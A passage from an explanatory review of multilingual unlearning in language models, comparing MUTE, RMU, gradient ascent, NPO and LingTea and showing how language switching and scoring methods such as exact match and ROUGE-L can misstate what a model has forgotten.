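The retain set also makes it easier for MUTE to appear to preserve other knowledge, because history and law are very different from chemistry. Diamant and colleagues found that RMU destroyed much of what a model knew about safe topics close to the hazardous ones. MUTE could have erased Llama 3.1's knowledge of biology and physics without affecting these scores. The experiment also used the same questions for teaching, unlearning and testing, so it doesn't show whether the model would fail on a reworded chemistry question.

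### MUTE doesn't show that English is enough

MUTE used three source languages. German, French and Italian worked about as well as English, Spanish and Portuguese, so English isn't essential to the method. But nobody has reported how well MUTE works with English alone.

The paper reports only one result for English-only training, using gradient ascent on all layers. Chemistry accuracy fell from 86% to 28% in English, but only from an average of 73% to 49% in the other six languages. Hindi-only training cut accuracy in Hindi from 64% to 2% and did not change accuracy in any other language.

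Gradient ascent in English, Spanish and Portuguese could lower chemistry scores to about 1% in every language, but history and law scores then fell from 59% to 20%, while MUTE kept them at 55%. But the two methods differ in both algorithm and number of layers, so MUTE's advantage could come from using RMU rather than from working on a single layer. Running RMU on all layers with the same data would separate the two effects.

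### When the model answers in Chinese

In the chemistry experiments, the model could be scored by the option it chose. Written answers are harder to score. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found that English-only unlearning could make a model answer in the wrong language, which hid information it still retained.

In one study, researchers invented 40 people and gave each of them seven attributes, including a birthday, a religion and a hobby. They wrote a question and answer about each attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, which made 1,400 pairs. They then fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B until both models answered almost perfectly in all five languages. After that, they used gradient ascent or gradient difference on English data alone to make the models forget some of the people.

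In four of the five languages, Qwen2 was answering almost every question in Chinese, so by the usual measures it seemed to have forgotten everything, including the people it was supposed to remember. To measure this, Hwang and colleagues split each answer into overlapping runs of three to six words and identified the language of each run. Their language-mix score is the percentage of runs that are not in the language of the question. The table shows Qwen2's results after gradient difference. "Same meaning" is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to contain the right information, whatever their language.

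| Language of the question | Facts to forget, exact match | Facts to forget, same meaning | Facts to keep, exact match | Facts to keep, same meaning | Language-mix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% | 100.0 |
| German | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% | 100.0 |
| Korean | 0% | 64% | 1% | 94% | 95.7 |
| Russian | 0% | 36% | 0% | 92% | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 86% | 94% | 0.0 |

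The average language-mix score was 79.1 for Qwen2 and 0.3 for Llama 2. Qwen2's average understates the problem, because answering a Chinese question in Chinese counts as correct. Without the Chinese questions, its average is 98.9.

Exact matching made the unlearning look complete, although Qwen2 could still state about half of the facts it should have forgotten. It also made the model look badly damaged, although it retained more than 90% of the other facts. Neplenbroek and colleagues had a similar scoring problem after detoxification, when harmless text in the wrong language dropped out of the results.

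The scores on the facts the model was meant to forget are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that each language had only 14 such questions, about two people. If so, the gap between 43% and 64% is three questions, and the differences between languages mean little, though the overall finding doesn't depend on them.

Some of the right answers were probably also lucky guesses. The data contain only two genders, three religions, three levels of education, ten countries, 16 hobbies and 20 jobs. A model that had forgotten a person but guessed a plausible value each time would get about 1.4 of the seven questions right, or 20%. Adjusted for guessing, Qwen2's average of 50% means it kept somewhat less than 40% of the planted knowledge.

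### One answer under three scoring methods

Hwang and colleagues used two scores that compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Exact match requires the two to be identical. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence makes up.

One of their questions is where a fictional person called Susan Ashley was born, and the reference answer is "This person was born in Mexico." After English-only unlearning, Llama 3.1 gave the third answer below, which names the right country in Spanish. The other answers are invented for comparison.

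| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person was born in Mexico. | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| This person was born in Egypt. | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Esta persona nació en México. | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Esta persona nació en Egipto. | 0 | 0.00 | No |

The second answer shares five of its six words with the reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 5/6, even though the only important word is wrong. The third answer reveals the fact but scores zero. ROUGE-L can therefore make a model that has forgotten a fact look as if it remembers it, or a model that remembers a fact look as if it has forgotten it. After unlearning, Llama 2 had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.87 on English questions about the facts it was meant to forget, but only 43% of its answers had the right meaning.

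Probability-based scores can have the same problem if they measure only one wording. A model that tends to answer in Spanish gives the English sentence a low probability even if it can name the country. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this because the letter B is the same in every language. Switching languages is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores on translated biology questions after RMU.

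Judging meaning is also imperfect because the result depends on another model and its instructions. Hwang and colleagues checked that GPT-4o-mini could match sentences across the languages they studied. They also found that GPT-4o-mini's scores for Llama 2, which rarely switched languages, followed the same broad pattern as the scores from exact matching.

### Why does the model switch?

Gradient ascent makes particular English words less likely. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve this by moving their probability to words in another language that mean the same thing. Llama 2 has weaker links between languages, so it has to move the probability to other English words instead.

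Two further results support this. When the researchers made Qwen2 unlearn the facts in all five languages, its average language-mix score fell to 0.4. When they trained it on the facts in English alone, it didn't switch languages after English unlearning. The switching seems to depend on the model having already learned the answers in a second language.

They then tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, with facts in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. After English-only unlearning, the language-mix score was 99.1 for English questions, 9.4 for German ones and below 1 for the rest. The model usually switched to Spanish. This fits the explanation well, because training had penalised only the English answers.

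Qwen2 fits this explanation less well. Training didn't penalise German, Korean or Russian answers, so switching languages avoided no penalty, but Qwen2 answered questions in those languages in Chinese too. It also answered in Chinese when asked in English about people it was meant to remember, even though gradient difference directly rewards the English answers to those questions. Qwen2 may have learned a general tendency to answer in Chinese. A weaker penalty reduced this switching for Korean questions, where the language-mix score was 66 at one-fifth of the forgetting strength and 96 at full strength.

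The choice of language may reflect how closely the model links it to English. Chinese had the highest CKA with English in Qwen2 (0.90), and Spanish had the highest in Llama 3.1 (0.94). But German was close behind in both (0.87 and 0.93), and the researchers measured only the first layer. The amount of Chinese and Spanish text in pre-training could explain the choice equally well.

### Scoring one fact in every language

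Even a score based on meaning can mislead if it treats each language separately. Suppose a model should forget two facts that it knows in eight languages. One method removes the first fact in every language and leaves the second untouched. Another removes the first fact in four languages and the second fact in the other four. Both methods could score 50% in every language, but only the first has removed a fact from all eight.

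Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore score each fact across all its languages. They taught Llama 3.1 8B 19 facts about each of 200 fictional people in eight languages, then unlearned some of them in the same eight. A fact's forgetting score is

S = 1 − (number of languages with a right answer) / (number of languages tested)

A fact that the model still gives in two of eight languages scores 0.75. Another version of the score uses the average probability of the right answer instead of the share of right answers. Three summary measures build on the score.

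- Separability (ROC) is the chance that a random fact from the forget set has a higher forgetting score than a random fact from the retain set. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.
- Separability (precision–recall) measures how far the facts with the highest forgetting scores are the ones that the model was meant to forget.
- Persistence takes the facts that the model fails to give in one language and finds the share that it still gives in another. Lower is better.

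The ROC and precision–recall measures can differ sharply when the forget set is small. Suppose a model should forget 38 facts and keep 3,762. All 38 have high forgetting scores, but 188 of the facts to keep score even higher. The 38 still rank above 95% of the facts to keep, so the ROC measure is 0.95. But only 17% of the 226 highest-scoring facts were meant to be forgotten, and the precision–recall measure is about 0.09.

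Something similar happened with pruning, which switches off the neurons that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set. The table shows results for written answers in the eight training languages when 1% of the facts were to be forgotten.

| Method | Separability (ROC) | Separability (precision–recall) | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
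| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| NPO | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Pruning | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Pruning ranks second, last or first, depending on the measure. It removed facts consistently across languages, but it also removed many that it should have kept. Persistence doesn't measure this loss because it covers only the forget set, so a model that had lost everything would get a perfect score. The ranking also changes with the share of facts to be removed. When that share was 5%, pruning ranked first on all three measures.

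With NPO, facts that were missing in English were usually missing in other languages too. At 3% forgetting, the model still gave 17% of the facts missing in English when asked in the other training languages, on average, compared with 44% of the facts missing in Tamil. A failed answer in English was therefore a better sign that the fact had been removed than a failed answer in Tamil. That may not hold after English-only unlearning, which acts on the English answers first.

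### A larger benchmark

The same group's *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) extends this approach to 5,000 facts in 12 languages. In each experiment, the model learns and unlearns facts in four languages and is tested in four more. The training languages are either English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, which use the Latin alphabet, or Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, which don't. The benchmark also compares each separability score with that of a model that never learned the facts to be forgotten. If that model scores 1.00 and the unlearned model 0.80, the result is −20%.

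The researchers compared gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO with LingTea, the multilingual method that Choi, Min and Choo proposed in 2024. LingTea came first in 58 of 84 comparisons in the training languages and 72 of 84 in the held-out ones. The researchers concluded that unlearning across languages needs methods designed for it.

Those counts don't show how much the results depend on the measure. In one test on Gemma 3 12B, with 1% of the facts to forget, NPO and LingTea lowered the average probability of the right answer in held-out languages by almost exactly the same amount, from 56% to 26%. But on the precision–recall measure, which scores by fact, NPO was 93% below the comparison model and LingTea only 48% below, so LingTea had been much better at lowering the probability of the right facts.

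But that result was based on probabilities. When the researchers scored what Gemma wrote, it still gave the right answer 73% of the time after LingTea and 68% after NPO, and both methods were about 99% below the comparison model. Across all the tests in held-out languages, every method was at least 92% below the comparison model on this measure, while the models before unlearning were 95% to 99% below it. LingTea ranked first in many tests, but some of those wins were therefore very small.

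*μ²-Bench* also found a less obvious kind of language switching. One unlearned model answered an English question in English but replaced "wolves" with the Spanish "lobos". A check on the language of the whole sentence could miss this, and a search for "wolves" would count the fact as forgotten. English was a held-out language only in the experiments that taught facts in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, so the model had apparently never seen this fact in Spanish. If so, a model can switch to another language without having been taught the answer in it.

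Even these scores overstate safety for hazardous knowledge, because a fact that the model can still give in one of eight languages gets a forgetting score of 0.875. The share of facts that the model can't give in any language would be a better measure of safety. Neither benchmark reports that share, and neither tests unlearning done only in English.
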